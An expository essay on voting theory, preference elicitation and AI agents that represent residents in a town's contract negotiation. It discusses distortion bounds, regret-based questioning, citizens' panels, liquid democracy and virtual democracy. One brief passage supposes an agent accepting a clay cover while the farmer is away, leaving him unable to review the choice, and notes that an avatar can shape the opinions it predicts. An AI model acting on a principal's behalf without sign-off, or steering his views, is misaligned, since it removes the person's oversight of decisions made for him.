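Voters in an ordinary referendum get a fixed question and usually have some weeks to think about it. In the town's negotiation the terms can change, so what people learn can go out of date as quickly as the retired teacher's ranking did. Suppose the farmer finds an hour for the survey after all and decides he would accept a clay cover with a thirty-year lease. If the developer then extends the lease to sixty years, the farmer needs to know whether the clay will last that long, and the survey may not include that.

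When an offer can change before the deadline, it is harder for people to decide when to pay attention and what to study. A resident who expects the offer to change has a reason to wait for the next version. If everyone waits for the final version, they may have only a few minutes to read it.

The problem gets worse if the developer negotiates with software. Suppose the full contract is 6,000 words long and the nurse reads 240 words a minute. One reading takes 25 minutes, so in her 90 minutes she has time for three readings and fifteen minutes of thought. A program could probably revise the contract much faster than she can read it. If it sent a new version every ten minutes for 48 hours, she would receive 288 versions and have less than 19 seconds for each. A list of changes would save her a lot of reading, but she might still have to rethink the noise clause whenever the lease got longer.

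The town could ask the developer to send no more than one offer a day. The developer might agree, since it also needs an answer, but it has no obligation to. Or the council could negotiate alone and let residents vote only on the final package. Residents would then have a single contract to read, but the council would already have decided which concessions to trade for which.

### Whether cues are enough

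Perhaps most residents don't need to read the contract, because they can rely on cues. A *cue* is easily available information, such as a party label or an endorsement, that a voter uses instead of studying the issue. If the farmer trusts the farmers' union and hears that it opposes the clay cover, he can oppose it too without reading the survey.

In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed Californians who had faced five complicated ballot initiatives on insurance reform. He compared well-informed and badly informed voters according to whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each initiative. On Proposition 103, badly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed voters who knew it. Badly informed voters who didn't know it differed from those well-informed voters by 49 percentage points. Lupia's scale gave people credit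 for knowledge on some questions they had left blank. Without that credit, the differences are about 3 points for badly informed voters who knew the industry's position and 36 for those who didn't. Knowing the position still seems to have helped a great deal, although people who knew it may have differed from the others in ways the survey did not measure.

This cue was useful because the industry had studied the initiatives, had an obvious interest in them and took a position before the vote. Voters could still have missed it, because the industry channelled money through groups that appeared to speak for consumers. Kang (2003) argues that voters are confused about ballot measures mainly because these offer fewer cues than candidate elections. Cues can also stop people from looking further. In the California local elections, Firoozi and Carney found that incumbents gained about three times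 as much from being listed first as other candidates did. Some voters seem to have chosen the first name with a suitable job title and ignored the rest of the list.

Cues could work well in a vote on the town's final package if groups that residents trust had a day to study it. They would work badly if the developer changed the offer after the groups had announced their positions. They would not help the nurse much unless a group in the town spoke for people who sleep by day. If the student follows the farmers' union on the clean-up clause, the council learns the union's view from her vote.

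Another reply is that uninformed votes do little harm in a large group because the errors cancel out. Suppose 2,000 residents study the final package and 60% of them support it, while the other 18,000 vote by coin toss. On average, the package receives 1,200 informed votes and 9,000 random ones, or 10,200 of 20,000. The random votes rarely split unevenly enough to change the result, so the side that most informed voters prefer wins more than 99% of the time.

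This works only if the errors aren't biased toward one side. If each uninformed resident has a 48% chance of supporting the package, perhaps because tired voters prefer the status quo, the expected total falls to 9,840 and the package almost certainly fails. The same problem arises with predicted votes if one program makes similar mistakes about many people. Even when the errors cancel, the farmer's agent can't learn from the votes how much extra risk to his well the farmer would accept for a larger yearly fee.

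## Deciding from a few answers per person

A council that doesn't want software to guess what residents think can ask each resident a few questions and decide from the answers. It may then choose a package that is worse than the best one available, and how much worse depends largely on what it asks.

### What a ballot leaves out

Suppose 100 residents are choosing between packages A and B, and each resident's values for the two add up to 1. Fifty-one of them value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49. The other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. If the council asks only which package people prefer, A wins by 51 votes to 49. But B's total value to the residents is 73.99, which is 2.84 times A's total of 26.01. The ballots don't record that A's supporters hardly care which package wins.

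*The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) introduced a measure of this loss called *distortion*. A voting rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best outcome's total welfare to that of the outcome the rule chooses. With two packages, majority voting has a distortion of 3. This worst case occurs when voters split evenly, the winner's supporters are indifferent between the two packages, and the loser's supporters care only about their own.

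Giving everyone the same total value to distribute stops one resident from outweighing the town by claiming an enormous stake. It also gives the farmer whose well is at risk no more than someone who will hardly notice the site.

The worst case gets much worse with more outcomes. If *n* people choose among *m* outcomes, the plurality winner has at least *n*/*m* first-choice votes. Each of those voters must value their favourite at 1/*m* or more, so the winner is worth at least *n*/*m*² in total. No outcome can be worth more than *n*, so the distortion is at most *m*². The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives this proof and an example showing that no deterministic rule, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, can improve on *m*² by more than a constant factor, even with everyone's complete ranking.

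For the town's 531,441 packages, *m*² is about 282 billion. The town has fewer residents than packages, so the true limit for plurality is lower, about 10.6 billion, but neither figure is a useful guarantee.

The Borda count puts no limit on the ratio between the total value of the best outcome and that of the outcome it picks. Suppose half the residents rank four packages in the order A, B, D, C and the other half in the order C, B, D, A. B wins on points because everyone puts it second. If everyone cares only about their favourite, B is worth nothing to anybody, while A and C are each worth something to half the residents.

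### Lotteries and the factor of 729

A rule can do better in the worst case by using chance. Drawing a package out of a hat has a distortion of at most *m*, measured by the average welfare over many draws, and the council doesn't have to ask anyone anything. With complete rankings, a well-designed lottery can reduce this to the order of √*m*, which is 729 for the town. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) found the first rule that achieves this, in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*. Earlier work had shown that no lottery can do better.

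It is possible to see why no lottery can do much better. Suppose the residents form 729 groups of 27 or 28 people, and each group has a different favourite. Any lottery must give at least one of these favourites a chance of 1 in 729 or less. If the people in that group care about nothing else, while everyone else values all packages equally, their favourite is by far the best package and the lottery will almost never choose it. The best package is then worth about 360 times what the lottery delivers on average. (The "order of 729" allows for a constant factor, here about a half.)

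This example assumes people who would value one package at 1 and another at 0 even if the two differed only in street lighting, and few residents are like that. Because the bound ignores similarities between packages, it shows only that rankings alone can't guarantee a good result. It doesn't imply that the town should expect a result hundreds of times worse than the best. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) argues that distortion agrees better with ordinary judgements about voting rules when the model allows for randomness in how people vote.

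The more serious problem for the town is that the 729 requires complete rankings, and each resident would have to make millions of comparisons to produce one.

### When preferences fit a map

The council can get much better guarantees if it can treat people and outcomes as points on a map, where an outcome is worse for a person the farther it is from them. Theorists call this the *metric* setting. Distortion is then the worst-case ratio between people's total distance from the chosen outcome and the lowest possible total. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) presents a deterministic rule with a distortion of 3, however many outcomes there are. Earlier work had shown that no deterministic rule can do better.

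A later rule with the same guarantee, Plurality Veto, needs only a favourite and a veto from each person. As Ye (2026) describes it in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, each package starts with one point for every voter who likes it best. The voters then take turns removing a point from the package they like least among those that still have points, and the last package with a point wins.

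In the earlier example with three packages, A starts with 6,800 points and B and C with 6,600 each. If A's supporters go first, they remove all of C's points and 200 of B's. B's supporters then remove 6,600 points from A. C's supporters remove A's last 200 points and use their other 6,400 vetoes on B. B wins because it is the last package with any points. B also won under pairwise majority voting, which needed everyone's ranking.

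As with instant-runoff voting, the town would struggle to fit in all the rounds, because each voter has to know what earlier voters removed. *Tree Plurality Veto* needs fewer rounds because it uses short lists, but its guarantee is weaker. With *r* rounds the distortion is at most 2*r* − 1, so the town could choose three rounds with a distortion of at most 5, or five rounds with much shorter lists and a distortion of at most 9. Residents would still have to find their favourites first.

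A lottery can avoid even that for almost everyone. *Random dictatorship* picks one voter at random and adopts that person's favourite, and in the metric setting its distortion is slightly below 3. Other lotteries do better but need more information from voters. Ye reached 2.5 in August 2026, and a month later *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) reached 2.1248, close to the proven minimum of 2.11264. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) points out that a rule can have any two of low distortion, low communication and no randomness, and proves that it can't have all three if people answer in a single round.

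Random dictatorship ignores the preferences of 19,999 residents. Its guarantee also holds only on average over draws, so it doesn't protect a town that signs one contract after drawing someone with eccentric tastes.

The contract probably doesn't fit a map at all. On a map, the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. So if the farmer and the student are both happy with one package, and the student is also happy with a second, the farmer can't be very unhappy with the second. But suppose the only difference is that the first package removes the polluted soil and the second covers it with clay. The student may not mind which is chosen, while the farmer could lose his well under the second.

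### Choosing a better question

Rankings are an inefficient way to describe what people value. *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) lets the designer choose both the question and the counting rule, without assuming a map. It measures the size of an answer in bits and compares questions by the distortion each one allows. The table applies some of these results to the town.

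| What each resident reports | Bits per resident | Distortion without a lottery | Distortion with a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A favourite | 20 | order of *m*² | order of *m* |
| A favourite, and whether its value is high or low | 21 | order of *m*√*m* or less | order of *m* or less |
| A complete ranking | 9.3 million | order of *m*² | order of √*m* |
| A rough value for every package | 2.3 million | about 16 or less | about 16 or less |

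In the last row, residents place each package in one of about twenty bands of value. This takes a quarter of the bits of a complete ranking and gives a far better guarantee, because a ranking doesn't record how strongly people feel. In the second row, one extra bit about strength of feeling improves the worst-case bound for choosing without a lottery by a factor of 729.

The first row shows that if the council asks everyone the same question, and the answer takes no more space than the name of a favourite, even the best lottery does no better than the hat in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. That worst case allows for any number of voters, so a lottery can do better in a town with fewer residents than packages. With 20,000 residents, random dictatorship has a distortion of at most 20,000, compared with 531,441 for the hat, because each resident has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being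 drawn and values their own favourite at least as much as the best package overall.

Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, settled how the length of each answer depends on the distortion *d* that the council accepts. If the council fixes the question in advance, each person has to send about *m*/*d* bits. If it draws one question at random and puts it to everyone, about *m*/*d*³ bits are enough. For a distortion of 10, that is roughly 53,000 bits in the first case and 530 in the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also report an older result that the council can keep the distortion from growing with the number of outcomes by asking different people different questions, with each answer no longer than the name of a favourite.

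These figures measure only communication, and a resident who places half a million packages in bands still has to think about them all. The 2019 paper says that when the voters are people, researchers need to understand how communication relates to cognitive burden. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) describes an intermediate method in which people rank the outcomes and then put numbers on a few of them. In addition to the complete ranking, about log² *m* numbers per person, or around 360 for the town, are enough to keep the distortion constant.

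### Asking only what could change the result

These ballots are all designed for the worst case, but the council can also look at the answers as they arrive and ask only what it still needs to know. *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* (Lu and Boutilier, 2011) bases such a method on *regret*. The maximum regret of an outcome is the most points by which it could trail another outcome, given what people have said so far. The method picks the outcome with the smallest maximum regret, called the *minimax regret* choice.

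Suppose the nurse, the mechanic and the retired teacher use the Borda count to choose among packages A, B and C, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The council knows only that the nurse's favourite is A, the mechanic's is B and the teacher's is C.

1. The council works out how far A could trail B. The nurse puts A first, so at best B is one point behind on her ballot. The mechanic might put A last, which would put B two points ahead. The teacher might put B second and A last, which would put B one point ahead. Adding these up, A could trail B by two points. The same sum for C also gives two, so A's maximum regret is 2. By symmetry, B and C have a maximum regret of 2 as well.
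2. Since all three packages tie, the council provisionally picks A and looks for the package that could beat it by most. B is one such package, and only the teacher hasn't said which of A and B she prefers, so the council asks her. She prefers B.
3. The maximum regret of B falls to 1, while A and C stay at 2. B is now the provisional choice, and only C could beat it. That could happen only if the nurse prefers C to B, so the council asks her.
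4. If she prefers B, then B wins whatever the mechanic thinks of A and C. If she prefers C, then C wins or ties for first place. Either way the council can stop.

| What the council knows | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourites only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The teacher also prefers B to A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The nurse also prefers B to C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The nurse instead prefers C to B | 2 | 1 | 0 |

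The method saved one question out of six. It also gave the council an answer it could use at any time. If the deadline had arrived after the teacher's reply, the council could have signed B knowing that it was at most one Borda point short of the best package. Regret measured in Borda points doesn't measure welfare, however, so a package with no regret can still have high distortion.

A question that is unnecessary for one set of offers can become essential when the offers change. The method never asks the mechanic whether he prefers A or C, because his answer could not affect the result. But if the developer then withdraws B, only A and C remain. The nurse prefers A and the teacher prefers C, so the decision depends on the mechanic.

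In this form, the method could not handle the full contract. *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, a longer treatment of the same approach, gives an algorithm for rules like the Borda count, and its running time grows with *nm*³. For the town, *nm*³ is about 3 × 10²¹, so the council would first have to shortlist the packages. If the council left out someone's favourite, that person could not restore it by answering the method's questions.

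### Asking while offers are on the table

Answering a question during a negotiation takes time as well as attention, and the answer may come too late to matter. Baarslag and Gerding (2015) and Baarslag and Kaisers (2017) studied this problem for negotiating software. Simple arithmetic shows when a question is worth asking.

Suppose the developer's current offer is worth 60 points to the nurse, on a scale where having no deal is worth 0. Someone negotiating for her is considering another package, which is equally likely to be worth 90 or 40 to her. The developer would accept it half the time and would otherwise leave the current offer open. If the negotiator proposes it without asking her, the average result is 62.5 points. If he asks first, he can propose it when it is worth 90 and take the current offer when it is worth 40, which gives 67.5 points on average. Asking raises the average by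 5 points, so he should ask if she would give up less than 5 points to avoid answering.

If the developer would accept the other package only one time in ten, the question is worth 1 point, because the answer would seldom make a difference. A negotiator therefore needs some idea of what the other side will accept before deciding what to ask his own side.

Waiting for an answer can also be risky, because the developer may withdraw the current offer and end the talks while the nurse is thinking. If the chance of that is more than about 7%, the negotiator does better not to ask her, even if answering is no burden to her. Over a twelve-hour shift, the chance might be large.

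When there are several packages to ask about, it can be better to start with one that has a lower average value. Suppose each question subtracts 5 points from the result, the developer will sign any package the negotiator picks, and the negotiator won't pick a new package without first asking the nurse about it. One package is equally likely to be worth 90 or 40 to her, and another is equally likely to be worth 70 or 65. The second has the higher average, 67.5 points to 65. But the first is worth asking about whenever the best offer in hand is below 80, while the second is worth asking about only when that offer is below 62.5. The economist Martin Weitzman proved in 1979 that the best plan for problems of this kind is to start with the option that has the highest such threshold and stop once the best offer in hand exceeds the thresholds of all the remaining options.

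Some answers also stay useful longer than others. The nurse's opinion of one complete package is little use once the developer withdraws it. If she says how much extra noise she would accept for a larger yearly fee, the negotiator can apply that to every later offer that includes both clauses, and she doesn't have to judge each new version. But people who can't answer quickly may have no influence on the moves that matter most.

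### Asking fewer people

The council could instead ask more questions of a smaller, random sample of residents. In a vote on one final package, a sample of 1,000 would estimate support to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Accuracy depends almost entirely on sample size, so a city of two million would need about the same number. If the town were split 51 to 49, however, most of the sample would favor the less popular side about one time in four.

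With a sample, the other 19,000 residents don't have to answer, but the people sampled are no better informed than anyone else. A *citizens' panel* is a smaller random group with time to study the question. The council might pay 150 residents to take two days off work, read the engineers' survey and question the developer. The farmer would be much more useful on a panel than in an opinion poll, because he needs an hour to read the survey.

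A random panel can easily leave out small groups. If 100 people live on the access road that the lorries will use, there is a 47% chance that a random panel of 150 will include none of them. The council could reserve seats for the groups that the contract affects, but it would first have to identify them. People can also refuse to serve, and the nurse might have to refuse if nobody could look after her children.

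A panel also can't offer the same kind of guarantee as a vote of the whole town. *Tree Plurality Veto* proves that in the metric setting, a deterministic procedure with a distortion of 3 needs answers from at least half the voters in the worst case, even with only two outcomes. If fewer decide, the people nobody asked could all prefer the other package. Choosing the panel at random makes this unlikely but still possible.

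In the framework of *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024), the council samples issues as well as people. It repeatedly draws a random resident and a random issue, and asks for that resident's view of that issue alone. It then chooses a collective set of answers from the sets it is prepared to consider. If each issue is a choice between two packages, a collective set of answers is a group ranking, and the council judges a ranking by how often it agrees with a random resident about a random pair of packages.

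If the permitted rankings are very flexible, one of them could fit the sampled answers but match everyone else's poorly. The *VC dimension*, a concept from machine learning theory, measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of questions for which the permitted rankings can produce every possible pattern of answers. With packages A, B and C, there are three pairs to compare. Rankings can produce all four patterns of answers for any two pairs, but not all eight patterns for all three, because no ranking can place A above B, B above C and C above A. The VC dimension is therefore 2.

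Qiu proves that the number of answers needed is at most

*c*/*ε*² × *D* × (log *D* + log 1/*ε* + log 1/*δ*),

where *D* is the VC dimension, *ε* is the error that the council will accept, *δ* is the chance of a larger error, and *c* is a constant. With that many answers, every permitted ranking agrees with the sample about as often as it agrees with the population. The ranking that fits the sample best then falls short of the best permitted ranking by at most 2*ε*.

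Suppose the council accepts an error of five percentage points and a 5% chance of exceeding it. *D* is 531,440 if the council allows every ranking of the packages, and at most 24 if it allows only rankings that add up separate scores for the twelve clauses. With *c* set to 1 for illustration, the first case requires about four billion answers, or 200,000 from each resident, and the second about 88,000, or four or five from each. The first bound is about 46,000 times the second whatever the value of *c*. The formula doesn't include the size of the population.

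The council needs far fewer answers this way because it rules out group rankings in which the clauses interact. The guarantee compares the chosen ranking only with other permitted rankings, all of which could be poor. Agreement also counts every answer equally, so a ranking can score well even if it would badly hurt a few people. Qiu lets more important issues come up more often, which helps only if someone has decided which issues are important.

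### Letting someone else vote

In *proxy voting*, a person appoints someone else to vote for them, as shareholders often do at company meetings. *Liquid democracy* lets people decide on each issue whether to vote directly or pass their vote to a delegate. The delegate can pass it on again, and the original voter can take it back at any time. The nurse might give her vote on noise to a colleague who also works nights, and her vote on the clean-up to the farmers' union, which might pass it on to an engineer.

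A person who delegates her decision no longer has to read the contract, but she has to find a delegate whose interests or judgement she trusts. Unlike someone who follows a cue, she doesn't need to learn what her delegate thinks of the latest offer. A delegate with enough time can follow the negotiation as it changes.

Delegation by clause has the same weakness as voting by clause. The shopkeeper's choice on noise depends on the payment, so if he gives his votes on those two clauses to different delegates, each has to know what the other will do. He could avoid this by letting one person vote for him on both clauses, or on the whole contract.

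Delegation can also give a few people most of the votes. Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right independently of the others. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. If they all delegate to an expert who is right 80% of the time, the group is right only 80% of the time, even though each person chose a better-informed delegate. Delegating to many different people would avoid most of this loss, but there may be too few experts to choose from, as in a town with only one engineer.

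The nurse can take back her vote if she notices that her colleague has started supporting daytime machinery. Someone who moved to the town last month may know nobody to delegate to, and would then have to study the contract herself or leave her vote unused.

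## How a representative agent predicts preferences from past choices

The newcomer who knows nobody in town to delegate to may still have years of votes, emails and survey answers from where she lived before. A representative agent could use that record to predict what she would want from the contract.

Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, proposed agents of this kind, called *voting avatars*, to address low participation. When Madrid asked its citizens to vote electronically on the renovation of an important square, only 8% of those eligible did so. Grandi illustrates the idea with a story about a citizen named Sylvia. Each day her avatar looks up opinions on the day's issues, consults other avatars and prepares her votes, and most mornings she ignores it. It has learned from the few votes she casts herself every month, her emails and social media, and their conversations about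 its mistakes. One day it suggests voting against extra visas for refugees from colonies on Mars, because she had read some dubious articles out of curiosity and it treated her reading as evidence of her opinion. She needs five minutes to correct it.

In César Hidalgo's similar scheme, *augmented democracy* (2019), each citizen controls a "digital twin" that could vote for them. Lavi (2025) reports in *One Person, One Bot* that Gudiño and colleagues later built very simple twins from each person's demographic characteristics and choices between pairs of options. Lavi proposes giving every citizen an agent that votes on all legislation and letting the citizen decide how much freedom it has. The proposal depends on first solving the problems of error and bias in language models.

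### Virtual democracy

Other researchers had already built simpler systems that predict people's votes. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for making decisions that come up too fast for a real vote, such as whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The method, which later work calls *virtual democracy*, has four steps.

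1. Each voter compares some pairs of outcomes, perhaps a few dozen.
2. A program fits a model of each voter's preferences to these answers.
3. The program combines the individual models into one, so that it can respond in a split second.
4. When a decision comes up, the program uses the combined model to predict how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule.

A system with more time can skip the third step and predict each voter's ranking separately.

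The model in the second step describes every outcome by a list of features and gives the voter a weight for each feature. Multiplying the features by the weights and adding up the results gives the outcome's average value to that voter. People don't always answer consistently, so a *random-utility model* adds a random amount to each value and assumes that the voter picks whichever outcome is ahead at that moment. If *β* is the voter's list of weights, the probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *z* is

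P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*)),

where *β* · (*x* − *z*) is the difference between the two average values. The function Φ, which comes from the normal distribution, turns this difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives 84%.

Suppose the nurse's weights are 0.8 for having the machinery run at night instead of by day, and 0.5 for every £100 off her yearly bills. A package with night-time machinery and £100 off is worth 1.3 to her on average, and one with daytime machinery and £200 off is worth 1.0. The difference is 0.3, so the model predicts that she would choose the first package 62% of the time. If the developer raises the discount in the second package to £300, the program can lower its prediction to 42% without showing her the new offer.

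The program chooses the weights that make her past answers most probable. If she compared ten pairs of packages that differed only in noise, and chose night-time machinery eight times, the best-fitting weight is 0.84, because Φ(0.84) is 80%. If she chose it all ten times, there is no best-fitting weight, because a higher one always fits slightly better. Without some correction, the program would treat her next answer as certain after ten questions.

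Noothigattu and colleagues fitted such models to 1.3 million people who had judged dilemmas on the Moral Machine website. Each model had 23 features, including whether the potential victims were crossing legally and how many were, for example, elderly men or dogs. The average person had answered only about 14 questions, too few to determine 23 weights. Kim and colleagues later improved the predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. In effect, the program fills the gaps in one person's answers with what is typical of other people. This is sensible statistics, but part of the nurse's predicted preference would come from other people's answers.

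Predictions become more accurate when each voter answers more comparisons. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters choosing among five outcomes, the predicted winner matched the true one 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. However, the artificial voters chose exactly as the model assumes, and real people may not. The same test was impossible on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would have decided together.

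A more ordinary use comes from 412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, where someone has to choose which food pantry or housing authority gets each donation. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with the charity's donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. According to the abstract, these people built models of their own views, and the models then voted on their behalf about how to balance fairness against efficiency.

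*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that each voter in this system compared about 100 pairs of possible recipients, described by seven features such as the distance from the donor and the date of the last donation. From these answers, the program could predict a voter's ranking of hundreds of recipients, and it got about 90% of individual comparisons right. Without the program, a voter would need more than 2,000 comparisons in the worst case to rank 300 recipients, and would have to start again with the next donation because the distances would be different.

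A hundred answers would take a resident about 17 minutes at ten seconds each, which is within the nurse's attention budget. That might be enough to estimate the 24 scores that describe someone whose preference on each clause doesn't depend on the other clauses, but not the 288 numbers that describe interactions between pairs of clauses. For someone like the shopkeeper, whose choice on noise depends on the payment, more answers wouldn't help unless the program also had a feature for that combination of clauses.

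### Voting with predicted rankings

The program still has to turn the predicted rankings into a decision, and prediction errors affect some voting rules less than others. Suppose 11,000 residents rank three packages A, B, C, and 9,000 rank them B, C, A. Most residents prefer A to B. Predictions are usually less reliable for packages that a person ranks close together, so suppose the program swaps neighbours in a ranking 20% of the time and first and last choices 9% of the time.

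The 11,000 residents who prefer A rank B just below it, and the program predicts the wrong preference for about 2,200 of them. The 9,000 who prefer B rank A last, so the program is wrong about only 800 or so of them. In the predicted vote, B beats A by about 10,400 to 9,600. A larger town with the same split would be even more likely to get the wrong result, because the errors favour B.

Kahng and colleagues prove that a similar reversal can happen under any rule that follows the pairwise majorities when those majorities form a consistent ranking. The Borda count is more robust: if one outcome leads another by a moderate number of points per voter in the true rankings, the chance that the predictions reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. In the example, B wins the Borda count on both the true and the predicted rankings. A resident who believes in majority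 rule would still object to B, since most people prefer A. The theorem shows only that a predicted Borda election is likely to agree with a real one. It also assumes that the errors about different people are independent, which may be false if the same program makes all the predictions.

### Building an agent with a language model

The programs described so far need somebody to reduce every outcome to a list of numbers. A language model can read the contract and the nurse's emails as they are, so an agent built today could work from much messier evidence. For the noise clause, it might take these steps.

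1. It collects the nurse's vote on the roadworks, anything she has written to the council and, if she has twenty minutes, her answers in an interview.
2. Its designers decide what it should predict, for example what she would say if the council asked her today.
3. It gives the language model this record and the new offer, with an instruction to answer as she would. Alternatively, its designers can train the model on many people's past answers first.
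4. It estimates the chance that the prediction is wrong.
5. It either acts on the prediction or asks her.
6. It adds her answer to the record with a date, so that a newer answer can replace an older one.

The second step is easy to overlook because a person's preference can change with what they learn and how long they think, while "what the nurse wants" sounds like one thing. The farmer, for example, could give three different answers about the clean-up clause. If the council rang him today, he would probably oppose the clay cover because he is worried about his well. If he had an hour to read the engineers' survey, he might learn that leaks are unlikely and accept the clay for a larger yearly fee. If he also spent a month thinking and talking to his family, he might decide that he has no right to take even a small risk with water his grandchildren will drink. An agent could try to predict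 any of these answers, and an accurate prediction of one would be wrong about another.

The council could check the first two by asking him before and after he read the survey. The third is harder to check, because nobody can be sure when he has reflected enough, and different conversations might lead him to different conclusions. The agent could also influence the result. In Grandi's example, talking to her avatar about the refugees helps Sylvia form a solid view, so the avatar has helped to create the opinion it will later predict.

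Designers have made different choices here, often without much discussion. Virtual democracy learns from the answers people actually give. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that visitors to Moral Machine may have been badly informed or hasty, but expect much of this noise to cancel out when the program combines the models. Lavi compares an agent to a lawyer, who uses expertise to pursue a client's interests. This is closer to predicting what the client would want after study. But a lawyer can ask the client to approve a settlement. If an agent accepts the clay cover while the farmer is out with his sheep, the farmer may not hear of it until the contract is signed. He might then struggle to tell whether the agent misjudged him or knew something he didn't.

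### Judging an agent by the outcome

Designers need a standard for how well an agent represents someone. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* that an agent should be judged by whether the group reaches an outcome equivalent to the one it would have reached with the person taking part, rather than by the more obvious test of whether the agent says what the person would have said.

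In their formal account, each participant has preferences over the possible outcomes and a *behaviour*, which gives the probability of everything they might say in each situation. A *mechanism* takes what everyone says in one round and produces the situation for the next, until it reaches a final outcome. This description covers a simple ballot as well as a long negotiation. An agent that is a perfect clone has exactly the same behaviour as the person it replaces. A perfect representative only has to leave the expected payoffs from the final outcome unchanged. To measure how far a group of agents falls short of this, they use

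max over *τ* and *Q* of *L*(E[*Q*(*ω*)] with the people, E[*Q*(*ω*)] with the agents),

where *τ* is a mechanism, *ω* is the final outcome, *Q* gives each person's payoff from that outcome, and E is the average over everything that depends on chance. *L* measures the distance between the two lists of payoffs. A result of zero means that the agents represent the group perfectly for all the mechanisms and payoffs under consideration.

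Every perfect clone meets this standard, but other agents can too. If the nurse would have written "nights please, I'm on shifts" and her agent writes "I prefer night-time machinery", the council will probably treat the two messages alike. But an agent that differs only slightly from her in each round could still do badly in a long negotiation, because small differences can add up.

Whether an agent is a good representative therefore depends on the mechanism. Suppose an agent correctly predicts the nurse's favourite package but gets the rest of her ranking wrong. It would represent her perfectly under plurality rule, but under the Borda count it could give hundreds of thousands of points to packages she hates. In a negotiation, it would make the wrong concession as soon as the developer refused her favourite. So the measure takes the worst result over a class of mechanisms.

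The standard works poorly when applied to one resident at a time. A single vote in a town of 20,000 almost never changes the result, so an agent that always voted against the nurse's wishes would barely change the expected outcome and would pass the test. Replacing everyone with agents at once is a better test, but it can still miss errors that cancel out. If the agents swapped the nurse's and the mechanic's votes, the total would stay the same.

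Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea with data from 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In each discussion, three to five people wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement that it predicted they would all accept. Each person then wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it.

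Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to write critiques as people's agents, using the critiques of 1,828 participants. They tested the agents on 462 other participants, who had discussed different questions. For each person, the agent received their opinion on the question, the mediator's draft, and what they had written about other questions. The mediator then used the agents' critiques to write a new revised statement, and another model estimated how much each person would agree with it.

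This estimated agreement fell little or not at all when trained agents replaced either one person in a group or everybody, but untrained agents lowered it significantly. In a separate comparison, another language model judged the revised statements against the originals. The score was 13% below the highest achievable when the smaller untrained model replaced one person, and 30% below when it replaced the whole group. Jarrett and colleagues think a single bad critique did so little harm because the mediator tends to disregard outliers. This also makes the single-person test weak evidence of how well an agent represents that person.

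The experiment also found that agents given only someone's demographic profile and the current discussion predicted that person's critique much worse than agents given what the person had written about other questions. Adding the profile to those writings made hardly any difference. This is encouraging for people like the lorry driver, who has written to the council for years. The student has written nothing about the site, so her agent would have to rely on much weaker evidence.

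In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would make rich people leave the country. The larger trained model produced the same warning. The smaller model missed it and wrote only that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances well. The two critiques are equally good by the outcome standard if the warning would not have led the mediator to change anything.

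These results are only indirect evidence about the town. Every participant had already written an opinion on the question, so the agent only had to predict that person's reaction to a draft. The nurse's agent would also have to predict her opinion. Another model estimated the agreement, and Jarrett and colleagues say future work should check such agents with real people. They intend the agents for simulations that help design better procedures, and do not recommend them as substitutes for human accountability.

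### When to ask

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed that a personal agent should ask its owner when it is unsure what they want and the issue is important. Both conditions are necessary, because an agent that asked whenever it was unsure would waste the nurse's ninety minutes on minor questions like street lighting, and one that asked about every important issue would interrupt her with questions it could already answer.

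A simple rule combines the two. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's prediction is wrong, *s* what the person would lose if it acted on a wrong prediction, and *c* the cost to the person of answering a question, in the same units as *s*. The agent should ask if

*p* × *s* > *c*.

Suppose answering a question is a burden of 0.3 to the nurse. If the agent estimates a 10% chance that it is wrong about her view on a clause worth 5, the expected loss from guessing is 0.5, so it should ask. If it estimates a 40% chance that it is wrong about a clause worth 0.2, the expected loss is 0.08, so it should guess, although it will often be wrong.

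The rule assumes that her answer arrives in time and that the agent will use it once. An answer it can reuse is worth more. If the clause worth 0.2 is likely to cause the same doubt in five decisions, guessing in all five would lose a total of 0.4 on average, while asking once would lose 0.3, so the question is worthwhile. An agent in a fast negotiation should therefore prefer questions about trade-offs that keep coming up.

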